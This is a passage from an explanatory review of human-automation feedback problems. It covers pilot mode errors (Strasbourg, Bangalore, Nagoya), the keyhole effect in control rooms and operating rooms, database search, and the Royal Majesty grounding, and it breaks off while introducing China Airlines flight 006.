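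The glideslope failure differed in testing the display itself. When the signal failed, its symbol disappeared from the screen, along with the bars that show the pilot where to steer. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that screen. Sarter and Woods did not time the responses exactly, so there is no count of how many were slow. As with a tank level that fails to rise, the pilots had to notice that something they expected was missing.

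Sarter and Woods then studied the A320, whose automation can do more without the pilot. They collected pilots' accounts of surprises for a study published in 1997 and followed it with an experiment in a full-mission simulator. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) reports that mode errors and surprises still occurred on the newer aircraft. There also seemed to be more occasions for pilots to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest this may be because the system acts more independently and its parts affect one another more.

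*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a crash at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The copilot of an Airbus A300-600 had accidentally engaged go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots kept trying to land while the automation adjusted the tail to raise the nose. They could not tell why the aircraft was so hard to control, and the autopilot's design at that time did not let them override it by pushing on the controls. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Both observability and directability had failed, and better feedback would have helped only if it had led the crew to switch the autopilot off.

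### What the crew notices first

Crews usually learn of a mismatch from the aircraft's behavior, so the time left for recovery depends on where the aircraft is. A crew that flies past the start of its descent at cruising altitude has time to correct the problem, but a crew on final approach may have only seconds.

Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilots have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and they get weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next, all at the same time. These conditions make one another worse. A pilot who understands the system well can predict a change and look for the right label at the right moment, which partly makes up for a poor display. A good display can likewise help a pilot who did not expect the change. The pilot at Bangalore seems to have lacked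 both a good understanding of the system and a good display.

If pilots miss a mode change, they may not have looked at the label, or they may have looked without understanding it. To investigate this, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots. According to *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), the pilots were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines. Each flew a one-hour simulator trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Air traffic control gave them a new runway before takeoff and later took them off their programmed route, so they had to re-engage modes they had left. The researchers also changed some mode labels artificially to see whether the pilots noticed, and made the glideslope symbol disappear near the end.

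The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check the label after selecting a mode themselves and often missed changes that the automation made.

One event in the study showed that pilots could look at a mode label without understanding what it meant for the flight. During the cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into VNAV ALT, which would prevent it from descending at the planned point. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that only four of the 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the label and done nothing. Many of those who missed the descent were surprised and could not explain why the aircraft had stayed level.

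More than half of the pilots who missed the problem had looked straight at the label that indicated it, so failure to look explains only some of the misses. A few may have been thinking about something else, since eye tracking cannot show whether a person takes in what they see. But pilots also had to notice that the label read ALT rather than PTH, remember what the difference meant, and apply this to a descent that was still some way off. A display showing the aircraft's predicted path continuing level past the descent point would have spared them most of these steps.

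### 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute

On January 20, 1992, an A320 approaching Strasbourg, France, descended into high ground, killing more than 80 people. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, note that the approach called for a gradual descent equivalent to a slope of about 3.3 degrees. The aircraft was instead descending at an estimated 3,300 feet per minute.

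On the A320, pilots could command a descent either as a flight path angle, in degrees, or as a vertical speed, in feet per minute. They set both with the same knob, read both in the same window, and switched between them with a push-button. An angle of 3.3 degrees and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute looked almost identical in that window, because both appeared as a minus sign and the digits 33. A small label next to the number showed which mode was active.

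The two commands produced very different descent rates. At 140 knots, an aircraft travels about 14,200 feet along its path every minute. On a slope of 3.3 degrees, it descends 14,200 times the sine of 3.3 degrees, or about 820 feet, in that minute. In the other mode, it would descend 3,300 feet, about four times as much. The Strasbourg crew had roughly 47 seconds to notice. In that time, the aircraft would have lost about 640 feet on the intended slope and about 2,600 feet at a steady 3,300 feet per minute.

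Johnson and Pritchett describe the mode mix-up at Strasbourg as speculation. Olson later stated it as fact, but gave the intended angle as 3.0 degrees, which would not have produced the same digits. Firmer evidence comes from two crews who survived the same mistake and reported it. At Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990, pilots intending a three-degree descent commanded a vertical speed instead and went well below their proper height. A ground proximity warning alerted the Gatwick crew, but the Strasbourg aircraft had no such system. Its pilot was also probably using a head-up display, a glass plate in front of the windshield that shows flight data. On that aircraft, it did not show mode labels.

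Johnson and Pritchett, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested how readily pilots would notice the error. They asked 12 airline pilots to fly approaches in a simulator with a head-up display and a copy of the A320's control panel. They misled the pilots by saying the experiment was about when they took over manually while landing in poor visibility. On each approach, the pilot called for a flight path angle, and an experimenter acting as copilot entered it. On the fourth approach, the experimenter engaged vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft began descending at 3,200 feet per minute rather than at an angle of 3.2 degrees.

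One pilot noticed the steep nose-down attitude immediately and had the mode corrected. Another took over after losing about 1,500 feet. Six took over after losing about 2,800 feet, when they were about 500 feet above the ground and, at their rate of descent, about nine seconds from hitting it. The remaining four did nothing before the simulated aircraft crashed.

All 12 pilots noticed and commented on the high rate of descent. Some knew a rule of thumb that the rate in feet per minute should be about five times the ground speed in knots, which gives 700 at 140 knots. But the pilots could not explain the high rate, and many hesitated. One attributed it to the flight path angle mode that was supposedly active, much as the Three Mile Island crew attributed the hot drain pipe to the valve's brief opening. Others asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, still not realizing that the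 aircraft was in the wrong mode. Only two pilots noticed the mode labels, both after they had taken over.

The radar altimeter may have influenced the pilots more than they realized. Its reading appeared on the head-up display only below 500 feet, and seven pilots acted soon afterward, although only one mentioned it when questioned. People notice a number that suddenly appears more easily than a label that has been there all along.

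The experiment was a hard test. None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display before, and the error came from their copilot, when a real second pilot might have caught it. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often trained A320 crews would crash, but they are better evidence about the order in which people notice things. The pilots noticed the aircraft's behavior first, and nearly all of them either did not act or acted before they knew which mode they were in.

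Johnson and Pritchett suggest showing the commanded descent graphically beside the actual one, as cockpit displays already did for speed and altitude. The pilot would then have seen the intended slope and the commanded descent as two different lines, without having to interpret an abbreviation.

### Poor monitoring, poor training or poor displays

Many people in the industry blame the crews for this record, because the labels were correct and in view and reading them is part of a pilot's job. None of the pilots in the MIT experiment checked the mode that the copilot had selected. Mumaw and Billman cite a safety team's analysis of 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost track of what the aircraft was doing. In all 18, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path beforehand. The examples Mumaw and Billman give include falling airspeed and steep banking as well as confusion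 about the automation, so the figure does not measure mode errors alone. They also list poor alerts and poor understanding of the automation as causes.

Telling crews to monitor better is unlikely to solve much, however. Olson cites research showing that people are bad at watching for rare events, and that pilots in automated cockpits mostly check the indications that should confirm what they expect. They can therefore miss changes they don't expect. In some flight management systems, for example, changing the landing runway deletes the altitude limits already entered for the descent, and pilots who don't expect this often don't check for it. Looking at the labels more often would also have done little to help the nine 747 pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and didn't change the mode.

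The case for better training is stronger. Mumaw, then at Boeing, argued that pilots learned how to operate the modes but not why each existed or when to use it. Pilots picked up a small set of procedures but lacked the general understanding needed to work out what the system would do in a new situation. Boeing proposed teaching a "simple but complete" mental model of the automation that pilots could reason with. Part of the argument was practical, since airlines can change a training course much sooner than they can replace a fleet.

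Sarter and Woods's experiment gives this view some support. Five of the six trainees at some point entered a new target but forgot to engage a mode that would act on it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience did not remove all the gaps, though. At least ten of the 16 pilots who left the autothrottle out of the abandoned takeoff were experienced, since only six pilots in the experiment were trainees.

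Weak feedback can keep pilots from learning. If a pilot misunderstands a mode but the flight turns out normally, the pilot gets no sign of the misunderstanding. Pilots can also avoid modes they find confusing, so years may pass before a situation exposes the gap in their knowledge. After the experiment, one participant told Sarter and Woods, "I never knew that I did not know this." Training managers told Woods and Sarter that the systems took more time to learn than the courses allowed.

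Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) tracked the eyes of two-pilot crews and found that crews follow modes by means other than the labels. This challenges the claim that the labels are a serious weakness, because a pilot who rarely looks at a label may still know the mode, and counts of missed labels could exaggerate how often crews are confused. But the evidence also includes the 747 study, in which 16 pilots failed to correct the mode, whatever means they were using to follow it. And if crews rely largely on speed, altitude and the feel of the aircraft, they can notice a wrong mode only after it has started to affect the flight.

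Training and display design can both be part of the explanation, because observability depends on both. In 1996 a human factors team at the US Federal Aviation Administration reached a similar conclusion about automation problems in general. In a report quoted by David Learmount of FlightGlobal, the team described them as "aviation-system problems, not just isolated human or machine errors".

It is harder to decide how much to leave to training. A pilot who abandons a takeoff has to know beforehand that the autothrottle will push the throttles forward again, because there may be no time to read anything. The A320's descent window was easier to fix. A later retrofit made it show vertical speed with four digits, so a pilot who had commanded 3,300 feet per minute by mistake would see 3300 instead of 33.

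## The keyhole effect in computer-based control rooms and operating rooms

The mode labels in an airliner's cockpit are at least always in the same place, so a pilot who thinks of checking one knows where to look. In a computer-based control room, much of the data is on pages that appear only when somebody calls them up, and until then the operator can't see whether anything on them has changed.

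In older nuclear control rooms, operators "walked the boards", moving along large panels where every alarm, gauge and control had its own position. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks On Crew Performance and Safety* (2002) contrasts these rooms with newer ones, where seated operators work at a few screens and the computer may hold thousands of display pages. The newer rooms provide far more data, but almost all of it is out of view at any moment. The result is the keyhole effect, the difficulty of knowing where to look next when a small screen or a single query shows only a fraction of the data.

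### What operators lost with the wall panels

An operator who has worked at a panel for years doesn't have to search for a gauge, because it stays in the same place. Even while busy with something else, the operator can notice a lamp coming on or a needle swinging.

The panels also let operators see what their colleagues were examining. Someone standing at the cooling-water gauges was visibly checking cooling water, but an operator's position at a computer console doesn't show which display they are viewing. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes the same loss in cockpits, where pilots working through multipurpose keyboards and screens get fewer cues about each other's actions and intentions and can end up with different pictures of the situation.

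The old panels also had serious faults, as the Three Mile Island operators found, and screens can do some things better. For the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues spoke to a senior operator at a chemical plant who preferred choosing controls from an on-screen diagram. On a panel with no diagram, operators had to remember which system each control belonged to.

### Deciding where to look next

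To show how much people rely on peripheral vision, Woods and colleagues suggest imagining working without it or any other sense that directs attention. Someone wearing goggles that blocked everything but the center of the visual field could still read any gauge on a wall panel, so all the data would be available. But the wearer would have to decide where to look each time from memory and guesses about what might have changed. An operator choosing pages on a screen is in much the same position.

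Suppose a plant has 300 display pages, and an operator has two screens and needs five seconds to read a page. The operator can see only two pages at once, about 0.7 percent of the total. Going through all of them takes 150 steps of ten seconds, or 25 minutes, even if the pages appear instantly. An operator who did nothing else would see a lasting change about 12 minutes after it happened, on average. The operator would see a one-minute disturbance only if it began within a particular 70-second stretch of the 25-minute cycle, a chance of less than 5 percent.

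If all 300 pages were on a wall, reading them one by one at five seconds each would still take 25 minutes. The wall helps because a change can catch operators' attention, so they don't have to read every page.

Real operators don't sweep through every page. They open the pages they think are relevant, so they mostly find the kinds of problem they already suspect. Software that points out abnormal values helps less than one might expect. Woods and colleagues describe a fault-diagnosis program that changed the color of a number on the screen from white to red while it tested a component, and to purple once it had diagnosed something abnormal. The color did not show what was abnormal about the value or why it mattered. To find out, the operator had to:

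1. think of other data that would help to explain the change;
2. remember which pages held the data and how to reach them;
3. find the right item on each new page;
4. keep the earlier values in mind while comparing them with the new ones;
5. close old windows before they covered something important.

Woods and colleagues call this serial access to highly related data. A wall panel with the related gauges side by side would have removed most of the steps.

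### Getting lost in nuclear and chemical plants

To study the keyhole effect in real work, O'Hara and colleagues reviewed research, interviewed specialists, drew on two simulator studies and walked through scenarios at seven industrial facilities. They use the term "interface management" for the work of finding and arranging displays, as opposed to running the plant. They expected this work to cause harm in two ways. Operators might give it attention that the plant needed, or they might concentrate on the plant, neglect the displays and miss data they needed. The researchers found evidence of both.

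An operator at one nuclear plant became disoriented in the display network for about 20 minutes, though the specialists did not consider this typical. A more common difficulty was finding a page that operators rarely used, such as a wiring diagram for failed equipment. At another plant, operators sometimes looked up a component's identification number in the paper drawings and used it to find the right page on the screen. A training instructor from a third plant could tell that a trainee was in trouble after a simulated shutdown when the trainee began paging through the display hierarchy instead of looking at the displays that were always visible.

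According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, operators also often preferred to use whatever was already on the screen rather than retrieve the best display for the task, sometimes even when they weren't busy. Some did not know that a better display existed. Others knew about an alarm but had already attributed it to the wrong cause, so they saw no reason to open the page that would have shown their mistake.

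A human factors consultant told O'Hara and colleagues about a more serious case, at a gas-cooled reactor in 1984. The computer registered high temperatures in the fuel channels, but the operators missed the alarms for two channels because the screens had too little space to show them. Half an hour later, another computer scan highlighted the problem, and the operators shut the reactor down manually.

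The evidence comes largely from interviews and walk-throughs, and the commission acknowledges that very few studies had examined the question directly in complex workplaces. The evidence therefore gives little idea of how often such episodes occur. The operators' responses to the problem are more informative. In the chemical plants, they gave each screen a regular use, which partly restored the fixed positions of the old panels, and they wanted more screens so they could do more of this. Even those who had worked with the old equipment did not want it back, so they seem to have missed the fixed positions rather than the gauges and handles.

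### A new monitor for heart surgery

Anesthesiologists dealt with a similar change in much the same way. Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, studied how physicians used a newly introduced computerized patient monitor for heart surgery during 22 heart and chest operations, most of which involved a heart-lung machine. The monitor's single screen replaced a set of separate devices, each with its own display. Physicians could choose among several windows and many menu options.

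The choice meant that physicians had to remember how to reach each view and clear away windows that covered readings they needed to watch. Cook and Woods found that this extra work tended to fall at the busiest times, a pattern they call clumsy automation. Woods and colleagues explain that the more trouble a patient is in, the more data the physician needs and the more they have to operate the display. The same monitor could easily look like an improvement in a quiet demonstration.

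The physicians adapted the monitor and their own habits, which Cook and Woods call system tailoring and task tailoring. They kept to one fixed layout instead of using the monitor's flexibility. They made adjustments during quiet periods when possible, and learned a few set routines to avoid getting lost in the menus.

These choices were sensible. A fixed layout makes the chosen readings easier to follow, but a physician who avoids the menus is less likely to see anything outside it. Woods and colleagues describe such adaptations as brittle, meaning they work in some circumstances and may fail in others. The 22 operations involved only one new system, so they can't establish how common the problem is. Still, physicians and chemical plant operators both gave up flexibility to keep information in fixed places.

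Some feedback problems in the operating room had little to do with navigation. Woods and colleagues also describe a device that controlled the flow of heart and blood pressure drugs during surgery. It had three buttons and a small panel showing the target rate and messages. In several incidents, it delivered a drug when it was supposed to be off, with little or no sign of this. The physicians noticed changes in the patient but did not suspect the device. They treated the changes by other means, and no patient was harmed. The physicians needed a clear indication of how much drug was actually flowing, which better menus would not have provided.

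### Visual momentum

Woods proposed the concept of visual momentum in 1984 as a way of thinking about how to connect displays. In *Visual Momentum Redux*, Bennett and Flach (2012) define it as the extent to which an interface helps people move between the information-seeking activities their work requires. When visual momentum is low, the viewer has to work out what each new page shows and how it relates to the previous one. Film editors face a similar problem when they cut from a street to a kitchen, and they can solve it by showing the outside of the house first.

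Designers can increase visual momentum in several ways. An overview shows the whole plant in outline, so operators can see where a detailed page belongs and perhaps where something is wrong. Landmarks, such as a large tank that appears on several pages, help people get their bearings after switching pages. Pages can also overlap, as a road atlas repeats a strip of one map at the edge of the next. If items stay in fixed positions, people can learn where they are and stop searching for them.

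The chemical plants that O'Hara and colleagues visited had overviews of this kind. Each section of the production process had a diagram, and in two of the plants operators could open a detailed page by pointing to a component on the diagram. They could also enter a page's identification number, but they used the diagram almost exclusively. Training also helped, since operators had to draw the diagrams from memory before they could work in the control room. Operators at the two nuclear plants had more difficulty, although their pages were also organized by the plant's functions or systems. O'Hara and colleagues suggest that the greater complexity of the nuclear displays may explain the difference. One nuclear plant had nearly ten times as many pages as any of the chemical plants.

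Bennett and Flach think the concept has been well received but that people may underestimate how much it could improve computer interfaces. They argue that designers need to apply it within each screen and each display on a screen, as well as between screens. They set out partly to collect successful applications, so their review is better evidence that the techniques can work than of how often they do.

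Landmarks and overlap mostly help people who have already decided to go to another page. To help someone decide, an overview has to show that something is happening elsewhere, which requires compressing a lot of data. Some alarm summaries in the chemical industry had one indicator for a group of pages, and the indicator came on when any reading in the group reached its alarm limit. The operator still had to open pages to find out which reading it was. If the indicator was already on, a second alarm in the same group might make no visible difference.

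### Whether larger screens would solve the problem

Adding screens puts more data in view, but in the hypothetical plant with 300 pages, going from two screens to ten would raise the share in view only from 0.7 to 3.3 percent. Some control rooms have large screens that the whole crew can see, which O'Hara and colleagues say partly compensate for the small ones. A shared screen also gives the crew something to look at and point to together.

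Large screens can also make it harder to know where things are. Robertson, Czerwinski and colleagues (2005) found in *The Large-Display User Experience* that windows and dialog boxes open in unexpected places, and that icons and menus take longer to reach as distances grow. Their paper covers ordinary computer use, where people keep opening and moving windows. A control room can avoid some of these problems by giving each display a permanent place on the wall.

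People may miss an important change even when the critical data are on a single screen. The controller responsible for the spacecraft's electrical and life-support systems had such a screen during the Apollo 13 mission in 1970. Woods and colleagues, drawing on Murray and Cox's history, describe how the pressure in an oxygen tank rose from 996 to 1,008 pounds per square inch in one second, then fell to 19 three seconds later because the tank had exploded. The controller missed the change, which affected two of the 54 changing numbers on the display. Trouble then appeared in many systems at once, and the team took 54 minutes to work out that an explosion in the oxygen system was the cause.

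The controller didn't have to call up another page, so this was not strictly a keyhole problem. But in peripheral vision, a falling number looks much like any other changing number. Putting more data on a wall restores what operators lost only if important changes look different from unimportant ones.

### Searching a database one query at a time

The keyhole effect does not depend on the size of the screen. An intelligence analyst who searches a database sees only what the query returns, which may be a tiny part of the database. Woods and colleagues describe analysts who were increasingly unable to read every report that might matter and had to search by keyword instead, then browse the titles and dates of the results.

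An analyst searching a report database is several steps away from events. Other people observed something and wrote reports, the database stored some of them, and the query retrieved some of those. The analyst can't readily tell how the retrieved reports relate to the rest, including whether better ones exist or whether something else in the database contradicts them. Analysts also need to compare individual statements, but the search returns whole reports. They are unlikely to tell from a report's title that one paragraph corrects a claim made the week before.

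Suppose an analyst reads all 60 reports returned by a query and finds 45 relevant. The analyst can calculate that the search's precision, the share of results that are relevant, is 75 percent. Recall, the share of all relevant reports that the search found, matters more here. If the database contains 50 relevant reports, recall is 45/50, or 90 percent. If it contains 300, recall is only 15 percent, though the analyst sees the same 60 reports.

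Agreement among the retrieved reports can give false confidence. Woods and colleagues point out that several reports may repeat a single press release, in which case their agreement adds no evidence. Early reports also tend to contain more errors than later ones, so a sample of reports from the first few days after an event may agree with each other and still be wrong.

A better search engine can improve both precision and recall, but it still searches only for what the analyst thought to ask about, and a list of results alone does not show what the search missed. Software that summarizes the whole database would save the analyst a lot of reading, but the analyst would then see the database only through the summary.

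Woods and colleagues suggest showing analysts what the database as a whole contains. They also suggest software that tracks how widely an analyst has sampled, warns when the sample looks narrow and proposes ways to broaden it. In 1998 these were untested ideas for tools that might help. One simple version would be a timeline of every report about a failed rocket launch, with the 60 retrieved reports highlighted. If the highlighted reports all came from the first week, and a large cluster of others appeared two months later, the analyst would have a reason to look there without having thought to ask about that period. The timeline would not show that all 60 reports came from the same news agency unless its designer had included the source.

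## The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty

In June 1995, the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty checked the ship's position in several ways, and the checks agreed for more than a day. Nearly all of them relied on one receiver that had lost its satellite signal, so their agreement did little to confirm the position.

The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston shortly after noon on June 9, with 1,509 people aboard. At about 10:25 the next evening it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island and about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) examines the same events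 from the crew's point of view, using the distinction between available and observable data.

### How the receiver fell back on dead reckoning

The ship's GPS receiver normally used satellite signals to calculate position to within 100 meters. The antenna was on the roof of the bridge, and its cable lay loose where people sometimes walked. The signal first failed at 12:52 p.m., returned briefly at 1:09, and disappeared for good just before 1:12. Investigators later found that the cable had come apart at the antenna. The NTSB writes that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, about the length of the whole voyage, but the ship grounded 33 hours and 13 minutes after the final loss of signal.

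Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from a known starting point and the ship's heading and speed since then. If a ship heads north at 14 knots for an hour, the estimate moves 14 miles north. If the wind has also pushed the ship half a mile west, the estimate doesn't include that drift, and the next hour's estimate starts from the wrong place. The Royal Majesty's receiver took the heading from the gyrocompass and the speed from the speed log. A wind from the east-northeast was pushing the ship off its route, and Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* puts the error's growth at half a mile an hour.

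The receiver indicated the change in several ways. It chirped for at most a second, like a wristwatch alarm. For the rest of the voyage, its screen showed the letters SOL, meaning it had no satellite solution, and DR, for dead reckoning. It also closed a switch that could have set off a louder alarm, but the installer had not connected one. Finally, it changed a marker in the data it sent to the autopilot from "valid" to "invalid".

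The autopilot's software ignored that marker. Raytheon made the receiver and STN Atlas made the autopilot, and their shared data standard had no agreed way to show that a GPS receiver was using dead reckoning. Raytheon's designers had the receiver keep labeling its data as GPS and relied on the marker to show that the data was bad. STN Atlas's designers expected a failed receiver to send blank positions, stop sending, or repeat the same position. Instead, the receiver kept sending new, plausible positions, and the autopilot steered by them.

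### Why the checks agreed

To detect bad positions, the autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded an alarm if the two were more than 200 meters apart.

The autopilot estimated the ship's movement from the compass and speed log, which do not register drift. A working GPS receiver measures the true movement, including drift, so comparing the two reveals the drift. After the cable failed, the receiver also calculated movement from the same compass and log, so the comparison showed no difference however far the ship drifted.

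Even with a working receiver, the alarm was better at catching sudden errors than slow ones. The autopilot restarted its estimate from each position it accepted, and a ship drifting at half a knot takes about 13 minutes to move 200 meters.

The officers had seen the alarm work when errors were sudden. Until early 1995, the ship's superstructure sometimes blocked the satellite signals for a few minutes. The map on the radar screen then jumped about, which the crew called "chopping", and the alarm usually sounded. The owner moved the antenna in February, which largely fixed the problem. After the cable failed, the map was perfectly stable, and Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the crew had come to believe that a stable map was a good one.

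The other routine checks had the same weakness because they also relied on the receiver's position. A second alarm would sound if that position strayed from the planned route, but the autopilot was steering to keep it on the route. Every hour, the officer on watch copied the receiver's position onto a paper chart. When the master, the ship's captain, came to the bridge, he compared the chart with the radar map, but they agreed because both used the same receiver.

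The master also asked whether the officers had seen the buoys that mark the traffic lanes to Boston, a check that did not depend on the receiver. The second officer had not seen the second buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", so his answer was based on the receiver as well.

### What could have revealed the error

A good deal of other data on or around the bridge conflicted with the receiver's position.

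| Data | Where it was | Who would have had to look | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters SOL and DR, about one-sixth the size of the position digits | The receiver's small screen, at the chart table behind a curtain | The officer plotting the hourly position | The receiver's normal screen, from memory |
| A position from Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land | Another receiver beside the first | The same officer | The GPS position |
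| Recorded courses of 197° and 000°, and a constant speed of 12.7 knots | An automatic log at the back of the bridge | Anyone with a reason to read it | The compass, at about 336°, and the ship's actual speed |
| Water depth | The main console, at the press of a button | The officer on watch | The charted depth at the supposed position |
| A buoy passed at 7:20 p.m. | On the radar, and outside in the glare of the setting sun | The chief officer | The charted flashing pattern of the expected buoy |
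| No buoy at about 9:20 p.m. | On the radar and outside | The second officer | The time at which the buoy was due |
| High red lights soon after 8:30 p.m. | Off the port side | The lookouts, who reported them to the second officer | The lights charted near the supposed position |
| Nantucket Island | Beyond the radar's 6-mile range setting | The second officer, after changing the range | The radar map |

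The depth alarm should have alerted the officers without anyone having to check the depth. They normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 meters of water under the ship, but it was still set to zero, the setting for harbors. The NTSB estimates that at the usual setting, the alarm could have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

A coincidence made the first buoy seem to confirm the false position. The chief officer was expecting the BA buoy, at the entrance to the traffic lanes. Another buoy, AR, marked a wreck 15 miles to the west-southwest, and by then the ship was about 15 miles off its route in the same direction, so the radar echo from AR appeared where the map showed BA. The AR light flashed every 2.5 seconds and the BA light four times every 20 seconds, but glare prevented the chief officer from identifying the buoy by eye. He told the master that the ship had passed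 BA, but not that he had seen the buoy only on radar.

The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C receivers at 5:00 and 6:00 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. This is difficult to accept, because the ship was then some 14 miles off its route and Loran-C gave the correct position at the grounding. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. Lützhöft and Dekker reply that it takes considerable mental work to judge an error from two sets of numbers without plotting them. Their argument is a good one for small differences, but an error of 14 miles would have changed the longitude by more than 15 minutes, so anyone who read both screens should have seen that they disagreed. The more serious obstacle to noticing the error was that an officer who trusted GPS had little reason to read the Loran-C screen. The second officer testified that he used Loran-C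 only as a backup.

Two fishing crews noticed the error without any of the ship's data. At about 8:43 p.m. one fisherman told another by radio, in Portuguese, that he had been watching the ship for half an hour and it was in the wrong place. They knew large cruise ships did not normally go there. One of them then called the "cruise boat" in English and gave its position, but not its name. If the second officer heard this, the call would have seemed meant for another ship, since the position was about 17 miles from where he thought he was. The NTSB considered it reasonable that he did not answer.

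### Comparing two independent positions

The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until somebody silences them, and navigation systems that compare positions from independent receivers. A display could also draw both positions on the radar map, joined by a line, with the time of the last satellite fix beside them. An officer looking at the map on the second evening would have seen two positions about 15 miles apart, even without suspecting the satellite receiver.

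An alarm on the gap between the GPS and Loran-C positions could also have worked. If Loran-C gave the true position throughout, and the error grew steadily from zero at 1:12 p.m. on June 9 to 17 miles at the grounding, the gap would have widened by about 0.51 miles an hour.

| Alarm threshold | Time to drift that far | Threshold crossed | Time left before grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 meters | 13 minutes | 1:24 p.m., June 9 | 33 hours |
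| 2 miles | 3.9 hours | 5:06 p.m., June 9 | 29 hours |
| 5 miles | 9.8 hours | 10:58 p.m., June 9 | 23 hours |

A 200-meter threshold would have been useless, because the two receivers normally differed by half a mile to a mile near Bermuda. A two-mile threshold would have allowed for that difference. If Loran-C had been wrong by a mile in the direction that hid the drift, the two-mile alarm would have sounded at about 7:00 p.m. instead. If the ship had at first drifted at half the average rate, the alarm would have sounded at about 9:00 p.m. Even if Loran-C had been unusable until 4:00 p.m. on June 10, the receivers would have differed by nearly 14 miles by then, more than six hours before the grounding. Thresholds are much harder to choose when the normal difference varies more or the danger develops faster.

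Like Woods and Sarter, Lützhöft and Dekker want automation to show how much difficulty it is having in keeping to its targets. On this voyage the autopilot would have shown no difficulty, because the position it received contained no drift to correct. The lack of correction was a clue, since the wind averaged about 16 knots from the side and the autopilot should have pointed the ship slightly into it. But with the ship moving at 19 knots, a drift of half a knot requires a correction of only about 1.5 degrees. An officer could easily fail to notice on a compass that so small a correction was missing, though a display could have shown the average correction next to the wind.

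The International Maritime Organization's *Performance standards for integrated navigation systems (INS)* later called for this kind of monitoring, with systems that evaluate inputs from several sources and give timely alerts. Alerts still have to reach the right person. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) describes a ship whose GPS receiver failed around a change of watch. The electronic chart and one radar continued by dead reckoning, and several alarms were sounding. The officer going off duty knew the cause and assumed, without checking, that the relieving officer did too.

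### Over-reliance and hindsight

The NTSB named four parts of the probable cause: the officers' over-reliance on automation, the owner's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. None of the officers had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge, and they had learned the system on the job. STN Atlas offered formal training, but the owner had not bought it.

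These findings drew opposite criticisms. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* complained that the NTSB concentrated on automation and neglected basic seamanship. This is unfair, because the NTSB criticized the officers at length for not identifying buoys, using the radar properly or checking the depth. Lützhöft and Dekker thought the NTSB had blamed the crew too much, since it cited research on why people monitor reliable automation poorly but still faulted the officers for missing numerous opportunities. In their view, these were opportunities only to someone who already knew about the error. Dekker's *They Should Have …* argues more generally that phrases such as "they could have" and "they failed to" describe events that did not happen, and so cannot explain the ones that did.

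The argument is convincing for the letters on the receiver. The officers knew what SOL and DR meant and had seen them on earlier voyages. They looked at that screen every hour for a position, and found one in the usual size and format. The crew noticed the letters immediately after the grounding, when they had a reason to doubt the position. The letters had been available all along, but did not help anyone notice a problem they weren't already looking for.

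That argument is less convincing for the missing buoy. The master's written instructions, posted on the bridge before the accident, required officers to call him if they failed to sight a navigation mark by the expected time. An officer could follow that rule without knowing how the voyage would end. The second officer knew he had not seen the buoy, but twice told the master that he had. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that he treated the buoy as a position in the lane, and the map showed that he had passed it. That may explain why he wasn't worried, but he had still noticed that he hadn't seen the buoy when he expected to.

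The red lights the second officer saw came from radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes, so ships in the lanes did not normally see them. The NTSB says that he should have given such sightings priority over the display. But he had to weigh the unexplained lights against the radar map, a line of hourly marks on the chart, the chief officer's report of the first buoy and the master's apparent approval. To do that correctly, he would have had to know that the map and the marks came from one receiver, and that the chief officer and the master had relied on it too. The main console did not show that this receiver had stopped using satellites.

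## Experiments with displays that signal changes and events

An automated system can hide a growing problem by compensating for it, as in the earlier example of an autopilot that corrects for ice on a wing until it can do no more. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that the fault in such cases was poor feedback, and that people were wrong to blame too much automation. Over the next two decades, several groups built displays meant to supply the missing feedback and tested them with pilots.

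### Autopilots that compensate silently

On February 19, 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, was northwest of San Francisco when its outer right engine slowly lost power. The uneven thrust would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then, Norman writes, the crew had too little time to work out the cause and act. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the pilots recovered it, and it was severely damaged.

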